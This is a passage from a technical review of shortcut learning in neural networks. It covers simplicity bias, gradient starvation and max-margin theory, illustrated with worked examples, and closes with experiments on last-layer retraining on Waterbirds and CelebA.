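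The threshold depends on where the shortcut's errors fall as well as on its accuracy. The noisy coordinate in Shah and colleagues' experiment is right 95% of the time, and all its errors fall in a narrow band where it is no better than a coin toss. A rule that is certain outside the band and undecided inside it needs only 0.1 extra bits per label. If the intended rule again took 10,000 more bits, the threshold would be 100,000 examples instead of 35,000. The experiment doesn't show whether the networks would have switched to the slabs with more data.

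To estimate L(p) for a feature, Marty and colleagues scramble all the other features and train networks on larger and larger samples. They test each network on the examples that come next and add up how much worse it does than the final network. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. This is close to a measure of availability, so the account doesn't explain why one feature is easier to learn than another. But the account can be tested, because it uses how quickly networks learn each feature alone to predict which one they will use when both are present.

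### When more data favours the wrong rule

The account also implies an upper limit on how much data is useful when the intended rule is imperfect. If the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, a more complex rule could identify the environment from small clues and use what is typical there to predict more accurately. With enough data, the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra complexity, and the learner adopts the more complex rule instead of the intended one.

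If the intended rule is right 85% of the time, for example, its errors add 0.61 bits per label to the total description length. A rule that makes no errors but takes 10,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total after about 16,400 examples. This is structural conflict, as in case (b), but simplicity bias hides it in smaller samples by favouring the intended rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on the training distribution.

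Marty and colleagues tested both thresholds on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was at least 5. The digits were red or green, and the colours swapped meanings between two environments. Some versions included a watermark, a column of pixels at the right edge whose pattern came from a separate bank for each environment. A network that memorised the patterns could identify the environment and so tell what the colour meant.

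The experiments used small networks with two hidden layers, trained on samples of increasing size. In the first test, there was no watermark and the digit always predicted the label correctly. Colour alone was correct 75% of the time, because 75% of the pictures came from one environment. The networks relied on colour in small samples and on the digit in larger ones. In the second test, the environments were equally common, so colour was useless without the watermark. The digit was correct 85% of the time, and each environment had 50 watermark patterns. The networks relied most on the digit at intermediate sample sizes, then switched to the watermark in larger samples.

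Making the colour less predictive made the first switch happen earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the second. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sample sizes at the switch were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. This is good evidence for the account on these data. However, the networks switched gradually, while the idealised learner switches all at once because each of its candidate rules uses only one kind of feature. Estimating description lengths requires training many networks from scratch, so Marty and colleagues used only small networks and simple pictures.

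### Do larger networks rely more on the shortcut?

A network is overparameterised if it has many more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) examined how overparameterisation affects minority groups. They reweighted the data, multiplying the loss on each example by a factor chosen so that all groups count equally. After reweighting, the background alone predicts the label correctly only half the time, which is no better than chance.

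On CelebA, the narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% in its worst group. For networks wide enough to fit every training example, that rate rose above 60%, although average error fell. The Waterbirds experiment compared classifiers of different sizes that took their inputs from a fixed pretrained network. The best small classifier had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best classifier that fitted every training example.

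The weights in the loss matter only while a model cannot fit every example. A model that fits them all has almost no loss in any group, so the weights no longer favour one solution over another, and which one it learns depends on its inductive bias. Sagawa and colleagues propose that this bias favours memorising as few examples as possible.

They prove a version of this for a linear classifier with many extra noise inputs that it can use to memorise examples. Of all the solutions that fit the data with a given margin, training favours the one with the smallest weights, and memorising an example makes the weights larger. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples, because that feature is noisy. When minority examples make up no more than about one in 2,000 and there are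 enough noise inputs, the worst-group error is at least two thirds. In a comparable case without noise inputs, it stays below a quarter.

This argument depends on the noise in the core feature. In Sagawa and colleagues' main simulation, the spurious feature is right for 90% of the training examples, and the core feature can identify the label only about 84% of the time. That is case (b), and only the reweighting makes the intended rule the better one. In case (c), the intended rule requires no memorisation, so a bias against memorising would favour it. Such a bias therefore can't explain why Shah and colleagues' networks memorised exceptions to a noisy feature when perfect ones were available. Explaining that result also requires a difference in how easily the networks learn the features, which Sagawa and colleagues deliberately excluded from their simulation.

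Later experiments found no general tendency for larger networks to do worse on minority groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that making networks deeper or wider did not increase worst-group error under ordinary training without reweighting. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size.

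These results don't contradict the earlier ones, since Sagawa and colleagues had also found that ordinary training does badly on minority groups at every network size. A larger network probably learns better features in pretraining, which would make the intended rule easier to learn afterwards, so the improvement may not come from size itself.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that larger pretrained networks generally have better worst-group accuracy, but only if the classes are suitably balanced. On CelebA and CivilComments, showing the network examples of the rarer class more often made worst-group accuracy collapse over long training. They attribute this to overfitting on the few minority-group examples in that class, which the network is shown repeatedly. The effect of size therefore depends on pretraining and on how training treats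 rare examples.

### Is this still underspecification?

"Underspecification" is a poor description of Shah and colleagues' result. The term applies when predictors have about the same risk on the training distribution, but a shortcut that is right 95% of the time has a clearly higher risk than a rule that is always right. They also chose their settings by validation accuracy, which would have favoured a network that used the slabs, but none of the selected runs had learned to use them.

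Once a large network has memorised the exceptions to the shortcut, its training loss is almost the same whether it relies on the shortcut or the intended rule, but its held-out accuracy differs.

The more reliable the shortcut, the harder it is to distinguish from the intended rule using a finite sample. If the shortcut is right 99.9% of the time, a sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions. The two rules then fit that sample equally well, even though the intended rule is better on the full distribution. With one or two exceptions, the sample favours the intended rule, but so weakly that a few labelling errors could produce the same pattern.

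A shortcut may also prevent a network from learning the intended rule even when there is enough data to learn it without the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two are equal (the parity function with k = 2). The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a fraction λ of examples. Earlier work had shown that, without the shortcut, such a network learns the rule from only slightly more than d examples (d times a power of log d).

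LaBonte and Muthukumar show that when the shortcut is present, a network trained on about the same number of examples gets nearly every majority example right and nearly every minority example wrong. Training uses each example only once, so memorisation plays no part. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, which makes exceptions very rare. They have preliminary evidence that when λ stays fixed, the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the shortcut feature.

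## How does gradient descent come to favour the simple feature?

The description-length account uses the length of each rule's description to predict which rule a model will learn, and the parameter-space account uses the share of weight settings that produce each rule. Neither account describes how the weights change during training. A model with two weights is enough to show how learning one feature can suppress the learning of another that predicts the label equally well.

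### Two features, one direction

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is the pair (3y, y). Both numbers always reveal the label, as in case (a), but the first is three times as large. Logistic regression computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 when the score is positive. Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Here the margin is

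m = 3w₁ + w₂.

The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

η · (3, 1) / (1 + e^m).

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, but every step points in the direction (3, 1), so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 3 to 1. The first feature is also three times as large as the second, so it supplies nine tenths of the margin.

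At weights (1.5, 0.5), the margin is 5 and the gradient factor is 0.0067, about 1/75 of its initial value. Training has nearly stopped, with the second feature's weight at only 0.5. Without the first feature, the same amount of training would have raised that weight to about 2.6. Learning the first feature removed most of the errors from which the model could have learned the second, even though the two features never disagreed.

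On the input (3, −1), where the features conflict, the score is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, so the model predicts the class indicated by the first feature with 98% confidence. This preference comes entirely from the scale of the inputs, because the score would have been zero if both features had been the same size.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found that linear networks are relatively unbiased even when the shortcut is much larger than the core feature. This seems to contradict the example, but their features were noisy, and they measured a network's reliance on the shortcut relative to that of the most accurate classifier. If each feature in the example matched the label only 90% of the time, independently of the other, the loss would have a single minimum, where each feature contributes its log-odds of ln(90/10) = 2.2 to the score. The weights at that minimum are 0.73 for the larger feature and 2.2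 for the smaller one, so the two features count equally.

With perfect features, the loss has no such minimum but approaches zero along infinitely many directions, and the features' scale determines which one gradient descent takes. Even with noisy features, the first step from zero weights points along (3, 1), so a linear model whose training stops early still favours the larger feature.

### Gradient starvation

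The name for this effect, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which studied features that differ in frequency. If one feature appears in every example of a class and another only in some, learning the first shrinks the gradient for the second, so the network learns the second more slowly.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, which left the boundary very close to some points. Longer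 training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

Their theory covers very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. The output of such a network is approximately a linear function of its weights, Φθ, where θ lists the weights and Φ contains the derivative of each example's output with respect to each weight. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each row of Φ by its example's label, then use a singular value decomposition to split the result into perpendicular directions. They call each direction a feature. Its singular value s is its strength, and the network's response z to it is a weighted sum of the margins of the examples that contain it. Feature i starves feature j if

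dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

where the asterisk marks the response at the end of training. In other words, making feature i stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature j.

They prove that this happens for two features when one is stronger and the two overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof assumes two classes, the cross-entropy loss (which for two classes is the logistic loss above) and a small penalty on the weights. Overlap matters because it lets the strong feature reduce the loss on examples from which the network would otherwise learn the weak one.

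These mathematical features may not match the properties a person would name. In the two-weight example, every row is (3, 1), so by this definition there is only one feature, the combination of the two inputs. The theorem therefore applies to "bird" and "background" only if they roughly correspond to separate directions in a network's derivatives.

Starvation can also be useful when the strong feature is reliable wherever people use the network, because ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, it no longer makes the errors it would need to learn chess.

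### Why a few exceptions may not help

The arrow in the chess book is never wrong, but in case (c) the simple feature is wrong on some examples. Starvation alone does not explain why the network fails to learn from them. If we add exceptions of the form (−3y, y) to the two-weight model's data, each has a margin of −4 and a gradient factor of 0.98 at weights (1.5, 0.5), almost 150 times that of an ordinary example. If they make up 5% of the data, they account for almost nine tenths of the total gradient factor, and they push the model away from the first feature. With enough training, the model comes to rely on the second feature alone.

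Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that irrelevant inputs can prevent this recovery. Their inputs have the form

x = (Bz, y, δ),

where z is a shortcut that usually equals the label, B is its scale, the second coordinate is a perfect core feature, and δ is a list of d − 2 random numbers that have nothing to do with the label.

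They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with B = 10, d = 300 and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, and its loss fell to around 10⁻⁹. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut was right, but only about 30% of the time when the shortcut was wrong. It had used the random numbers to fit the training examples where the shortcut was wrong.

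The explanation starts from a known result about linear models. If some linear classifier separates the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A classifier can reach that margin in two ways:

- It can give the core feature a weight of 1 and ignore everything else. The weight vector then has a squared length of 1.
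- It can give the shortcut a weight of 1/B, which adds only 1/B² to the squared length but leaves the exceptions with a margin of −1. It then has to raise their margins by 2 using the random numbers.

The second way can be very cheap. The classifier multiplies each exception's random numbers by its label, adds up the resulting lists and uses a scaled version of the total as its weights. An exception's own numbers match these weights closely, so its margin rises in proportion to d. For an ordinary example, the matches and mismatches mostly cancel, leaving a random change that grows only like √d. With k exceptions, these weights have a squared length of about 4k/d. If there are 10 exceptions, 1,000 random numbers and a shortcut with B = 10, the total is roughly 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature. (This ignores the random changes, which raise the cost somewhat.)

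Puli and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that there are n training examples, with n large enough, and that fewer than a tenth of them are exceptions. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that if

d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin solution satisfies

B w_z > w_y,

where w_z is the weight on the shortcut and w_y the weight on the core feature. The shortcut then outweighs the core feature, and accuracy on new exceptions is no better than chance.

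The bias against memorising that Sagawa and colleagues described does not explain on its own why a network passes over a perfect core feature. This result does so by comparing the weight each solution needs. When the shortcut is much larger than the core feature, using the shortcut and memorising a few exceptions takes less weight than using the core feature.

Puli and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. The model still needs many more weights than exceptions, so the argument still depends on memorisation. Their experiment is also close to the limit of the theorem's conditions. With about 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples and d = 300, the first condition holds only if C₁ is below about 0.4, and the theorem establishes only that some suitable constant exists.

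They also prove that, if there are more training examples than inputs, a linear classifier with the same margin on every example must rely on the core feature alone. This motivates their remedy, a set of loss functions that discourage very large margins. The result depends on the training data containing exceptions to the shortcut. The original two-weight example has no exceptions, and there the first feature supplies nine tenths of the margin even though every example has the same margin throughout training.

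### Are large margins the only cause?

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that they are not. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network, it stays fixed during training, and its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns at separate rates. With the squared loss, the error along the i-th pattern after time t is

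(initial error) × e^(−ηλ_i t),

where λ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the first pattern's error has fallen to 1% of its initial value when the second's is still at 63%.

This account differs from gradient starvation. Under the squared loss, the patterns do not interfere with each other, so the network eventually learns the slow one too. Starvation comes from cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks for any example the network already classifies confidently.

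Lim and colleagues apply the kernel to a linear network and data in Gaussian clusters, which are clouds of points around a centre. Most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut matches the label. They prove that patterns pointing towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, assuming centres of similar length, so the network learns them first. To find out whether this advantage lasts, they work out the best linear fit under the squared loss. If the cluster centres μ_k are perpendicular, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

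π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data and V is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%, both with centres of length 1. If V = 1, the larger cluster's direction gets 6.5 times the weight of the smaller one's. If V = 0.01, it gets only 1.2 times the weight. A lasting advantage therefore requires spread within the clusters as well as unequal sizes.

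Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that discourage large outputs, and a remedy from Pezeshki and colleagues does the same. Lim and colleagues prove that as a penalty on squared outputs becomes very strong, the relative weights under cross-entropy approach those under the squared loss. These weights still favour the larger clusters, so controlling the margin does not necessarily remove the shortcut.

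The two results are compatible because they concern different data. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core feature equals the label, so a classifier that uses it alone has a squared loss of zero. When there are more examples than inputs, no other linear classifier does. In Lim and colleagues' data, every direction is blurred, and the weights in the formula minimise the loss on the training distribution. Among linear functions, their case is closer to structural conflict than to a choice between equally good solutions. The formula assumes perpendicular centres, so it does not fully describe the problem with backgrounds. Ducks on land have the same background as sparrows on land, so the centres of those two clusters would not be perpendicular.

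Some evidence also comes from non-linear networks. Lim and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18 and measured how closely different labels aligned with the largest eigenfunctions of its kernel. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the "shortcut labels" aligned more closely than the true ones. This test is partly circular, because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions. A cleaner test used digits with a small patch in the corner that was correlated with the label. As the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, the patch's alignment with the kernel of a small fully connected network increased.

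Lim and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues are an imperfect guide to a trained network. A longer cluster centre raises the eigenvalue but can lower the weight in the best fit, so the features a network learns first are not always the ones that influence it most in the end.

### Networks with one hidden layer

All these proofs concern linear or linearised models, in which a feature's simplicity plays little part. A linear classifier, for example, cannot make use of a slab coordinate. Shah and colleagues prove a result for a network that could use either a linear or a slab coordinate.

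In their data, the first coordinate is linear: it is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is a 3-slab, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 or +1. Each determines the label by itself. The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The network has k hidden ReLU units and computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j · ReLU(Σ_i w_ij x_i).

The output weights v_j are +1/√k or −1/√k at random and stay fixed, so training changes only the hidden weights w_ij. The theorem makes these assumptions:

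- The initial hidden weights are random and small, with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d).
- The number of training examples is at least of order d² and at most polynomial in d, and each batch contains a constant fraction of them.
- The dimension d is larger than order √k log k, which still allows networks with far more weights than examples.
- Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1.

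After a constant number of steps, the network's test error is close to zero, and with high probability every hidden unit j satisfies

|w_1j| ≈ 2/√k and |w_2j| = O(1/(√(dk) log d)),

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". The linear coordinate's weight is larger than the slab's by a factor of at least order √d, and the slab's weight has barely changed from its initial value. The noise weights of each unit also stay small.

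The reason may be that the two coordinates have different averages when multiplied by the label. The linear coordinate averages 1, while the slab coordinate averages 0 because its values of −1 and +1 cancel out. When the weights are small, the first gradient steps depend mainly on these averages, so they strengthen the linear coordinate and hardly affect the slab. By the time a unit could start to use the slab, the margins are close to 1 and the hinge loss is nearly zero. This is gradient starvation again, except that the network now learns the linear coordinate first because it is simpler rather than larger. Shah and colleagues note that the result holds even when the classes are much closer together on the linear coordinate than on the slab.

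Shah and colleagues describe this as simplicity bias at the expense of margin, whereas Puli and colleagues blame the pull towards large margins. The two claims use different margins. Shah and colleagues mean the distance that an input must move before the classification flips. In a linear model, that distance is the margin of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so a bias towards large scores for a given size of weights is also a bias towards large distances. In a non-linear network, a large score for a given size of weights does not guarantee a large distance. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a classifier can have the largest possible margin in the network's hidden space and a small one in the input space.

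In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) study infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on cross-entropy leads these networks to a max-margin solution, with the margin measured relative to the size of the weights. They derive that solution for a broad class of data in which only one coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, and all the coordinates are independent given the label. The solution uses that coordinate alone, however many of the others could also classify the data perfectly with a more complex boundary. It needs only two kinds of hidden unit, one for each class.

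The theorem covers many more kinds of data than Shah and colleagues' and applies when both layers are trained, but it assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that training converges. It also requires the threshold coordinate to be at least 1 in size, while the complex coordinates take values that include −1, 0 and +1. It therefore doesn't cover very faint linear features, like the ones that convolutional networks ignored in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiment.

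### Fixed kernels and learned features

Morwani and colleagues' main theorem applies to the "rich" regime, in which hidden units change direction during training and can specialise in a feature. Lim and colleagues' result about the order of learning, though not their formula for the best fit, relies on the "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move and the kernel stays fixed. The two papers also explain different things. In Lim and colleagues' account, a shortcut does well because it is common in the data. In Morwani and colleagues' account, every coordinate is always informative, and the shape of the boundary determines which one the network favours.

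The preference for simple boundaries can also arise in the lazy regime. For one dataset, Morwani and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution in this regime also predicts labels from the linear coordinate alone. The conditions are stricter, since that coordinate must be at least 7 in size and the number of dimensions must be large. The conclusion is also weaker, because scrambling the other coordinates leaves the predicted labels unchanged but may change the scores.

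They tested both regimes by training a network with 100 hidden units on features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the network in the rich regime was 91.9% accurate. They identified the three directions, out of 2,048, that mattered most to it, then made mixtures that kept one picture's position along those directions and took everything else from another picture. The network's predictions for these mixtures matched the first picture's label 91.5% of the time. They matched the second picture's label 62.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance if 77% of the birds were landbirds. In the lazy regime, six directions were enough for a similar result.

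This is weaker evidence for simplicity bias than it may seem, because any linear classifier with two classes depends on a single direction, whether it uses one property of the picture or fifty. Morwani and colleagues therefore also require that a new network trained on the remaining directions do well, and they found that it did. So the first network had left useful information unused, but the test doesn't show whether its three directions represented birds or backgrounds.

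### How a shortcut suppresses XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the competition between a linear shortcut and a harder feature throughout the training of a two-layer network, with both layers trained. They use the data from their proof in the previous section, where the label is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs. Neither input alone gives any information about the label. The shortcut is x₃, the third of the d inputs, which is wrong in a fraction λ of examples.

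Each hidden unit has input weights **w** and an output weight a. The analysis tracks two parts of **w**: the weight on the shortcut, w_sp, and the part that points in the direction useful for XOR, w_sig. Both start small, at about the same size.

Phase Ia is very short, lasting about √(log d / d)/η steps. A unit with a positive output weight helps the shortcut rule if it responds to x₃ = +1, and a unit with a negative output weight helps if it responds to x₃ = −1. About half the units start with a shortcut weight of the wrong sign, and during this phase those weights shrink to zero and then grow with the right sign.

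In phase Ib, the shortcut weight grows exponentially, with each step adding roughly

η(|w_sp| + θ),

where θ is the scale of the initial weights. The XOR part can also grow exponentially, but the constant term in its equation is smaller by a factor of about √d. The shortcut's advantage at this stage is a head start, and nothing yet suppresses XOR. After about log log d/η steps, the network's answer on nearly every input is simply the sign of the shortcut.

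Phase II takes up most of training. The margins settle into a symmetrical pattern, at about +γ for examples on which the shortcut is right and −γ for the exceptions, where γ is the average squared shortcut weight. The shortcut weight now changes by about

η w_sp (1 − λ − ψ(γ)) per step,

where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). As γ grows, ψ(γ) approaches 1 and the growth slows down. The growth of the XOR part shrinks by a factor of about e^(−γ), because the majority examples have little gradient left. It therefore remains tiny through about log d/η steps, by which time a network trained without the shortcut would have learned XOR.

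In one version of the result, the total number of examples is also roughly the number a network needs to learn XOR alone. In another, with much smaller initial weights, the network trains on far more data and still does not learn XOR.

The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d. The shortcut weight grows only while e^(−γ) exceeds λ, and e^(−γ) falls to about 1/log d by the end of phase II. If exceptions were more common than that, the shortcut weight would start to shrink. For a million inputs, 1/log d is about 0.07, so the theorem describes data with very few exceptions. Phases Ia and Ib do not need this condition.

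### When exceptions stay common

For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised analysis of a single hidden unit. In the analysis, the shortcut's margin stops growing when

γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ),

which is the log-odds of the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, this is 2.94, the same weight that the best predictor gave the background in case (b) of the opening section.

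At that point, the majority examples and the exceptions push the shortcut weight equally hard in opposite directions. Both groups still push towards XOR, because XOR gives the correct label for every example. The XOR part then grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ. The table shows the results of these formulas when the XOR part starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

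| Exceptions | Shortcut's margin | Growth rate of XOR | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.280 | 27 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

In this idealised case, the network still learns XOR, but the shortcut delays that learning, and the delay grows as exceptions to the shortcut become rarer. Whether a network learns the intended rule could then depend on when training stops.

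The simulations, with 100 inputs and as few as ten hidden units, show a similar pattern. When exceptions are common enough, the shortcut weights rise and then fall, and several units learn XOR around step 500. The units separate into two groups, one for XOR and one for the shortcut, so the network retains the shortcut after learning the intended rule, though it eventually classifies both groups of examples correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a proof for whole networks open because their argument relies on symmetrical margins, which disappear when λ is large.

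These runs draw new examples at every step, so the network, unlike Puli and colleagues' model, cannot memorise the exceptions. A network that makes many passes over a small dataset may memorise them, and they would then stop providing a gradient long before XOR had caught up with the simple feature.

### Which results reach larger networks?

None of these proofs covers a non-linear network with more than one hidden layer unless it linearises the network first. The table compares each proof's assumptions with the largest relevant experiments.

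| Source | Network in the proof | Experiments beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Linearised, two features | ResNet-50 on CelebA |
| Puli and colleagues | Linear | Neural networks on image and text tasks |
| Lim and colleagues | Linear | Pretrained ResNet-18 |
| Shah and colleagues | One hidden layer, finite width | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and others |
| Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, infinite width | One hidden layer on ResNet-50 features |
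| LaBonte and Muthukumar | One hidden layer, finite width | Small simulations only |

Shah and colleagues have the strongest evidence that deep networks also favour the simple feature, since scrambling it reduced the performance of several standard architectures to chance. That doesn't show that the cause is the one in their theorem. The deep-network evidence for gradient starvation and for the large-margin account comes mostly from remedies, which are nearly the same for both. A penalty on large outputs limits the margin and also keeps some gradient available for weaker features, so its success on CelebA supports both explanations without distinguishing between them.

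The linear results may still matter when people freeze a large pretrained network and train only a new final layer. This common practice amounts to logistic regression on the network's features, so Puli and colleagues' argument could apply directly if the shortcut is large among those features and there are many more features than exceptions.

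## Does a network that relies on a shortcut still learn the intended feature?

When Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple feature in their data, accuracy fell to chance, so their networks were not using the complex features. That result doesn't show whether the complex features could be decoded from the networks' activations. The answer affects how much of a network needs retraining. If a bird classifier that relies on the background also computes what kind of bird is in the picture, retraining its final layer may be enough to correct it. If it doesn't, the earlier layers need retraining too.

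### Retraining the last layer

In a ResNet-50, everything before the final layer turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, and the final layer takes weighted sums of them. Kirichenko and colleagues replace only those weights. On Waterbirds, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the usual training set.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest. Pass held-out pictures through the frozen network and record the 2,048 numbers for each.
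3. Balance the held-out pictures by keeping all of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. The background now matches the bird only half the time.
4. Rescale each of the 2,048 numbers to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a logistic regression to predict the kind of bird. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets many of them to exactly zero.
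5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random selections and average the weights.

A new final layer could also learn a shortcut, as Puli and colleagues' argument about linear models suggests. The balancing in step 3 prevents this for the background, because the background no longer helps predict the label.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after retraining. For the last column, Kirichenko and colleagues removed all minority-group examples from the first stage and used them only to fit the final layer.

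| Benchmark | Worst group | Mean | Worst group, no minority examples in first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 | 31.9 → 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 | 21.7 → 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 | 66.0 → 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 | 8.4 → 66.5 |

Mean accuracy falls because it reflects the training distribution, where the spurious feature does help.

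Most of the information about the birds must already have been in the frozen activations, because the balanced pictures alone could not have taught the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on only those pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%.

Step 2 also works better with pictures that are new to the network. On CelebA, refitting the final layer on a balanced part of the original training set gave only 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for held-out pictures. The network had probably memorised some of the training exceptions, so its activations for them were a poor guide to new ones. The 89.0% in the last column fits this explanation, since that network had never trained on the exceptions before its final layer was refitted.

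### Birds without backgrounds

A simpler test is to leave the network unchanged and remove the background from the test pictures. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained with perfectly matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but it scored 94% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

They also reversed the task, training the network to identify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. Networks therefore don't always favour the background over the bird, and the pattern is much the same whether they are trained to predict the bird or the background.

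The network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two cues thus add up, much as the log-odds do in case (b) of the opening section. This suggests how the network can recognise a bird and still give the wrong answer, since a misleading background can outweigh the bird. On Waterbirds, the bird is therefore both decodable and used, but the network gives it too little weight.

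### Where did the bird features come from?

A network can have features that did not come from its training on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of three kinds of network to find out how much the bird features depended on training on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after this retraining.

| Training before the last layer is refitted | Waterbirds | CelebA |
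|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Benchmark only, from random weights | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet, then benchmark | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Most of the success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues also saw this in a larger pretrained network, ConvNeXt Large, which reached 94.0% without any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features. The benchmark is too small for a network that starts from random weights to learn much about birds.

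CelebA gives better evidence that a network learns the intended feature during training on correlated data, because features learned from scratch on it work better than ImageNet features. However, hair colour is presumably much easier to learn than the difference between a gull and a sparrow.

A linear probe can recover features even from an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained linear probes on networks with random weights. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes recovered an object's colour perfectly. On Navon figures, they identified both the large letter and the small ones with over 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 4.3%. Random layers keep some of the information in the picture, and a probe can learn to use it.

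A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues made one for stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder pair of classes. They trained one ResNet-20 on the stacked pictures and another on the top half alone, both from random weights, then fitted a new last layer on each to classify the bottom half. The second network had never been trained on anything in the bottom half, but it still gave these worst-group accuracies:

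- 92.5% when the bottom half showed a handwritten 7 or 9
- 92.1% when it showed a coat or a dress
- 61.4% when it showed a car or a truck

When the top half had always matched the label in training, the network trained on stacked pictures clearly beat this baseline only on the digits, where it reached 99% accuracy. On clothes and vehicles it only did about as well as the baseline, so the high decoding accuracy for clothes isn't evidence that the network learned about clothes from the stacked pictures. But when the top half was wrong in 1% or 5% of the training examples, the network beat the baseline on all three datasets.

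### Does robust training produce better features?

Some training methods, such as group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), use group labels to improve worst-group accuracy. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. Its success might come from better features or from better weights in the final layer.

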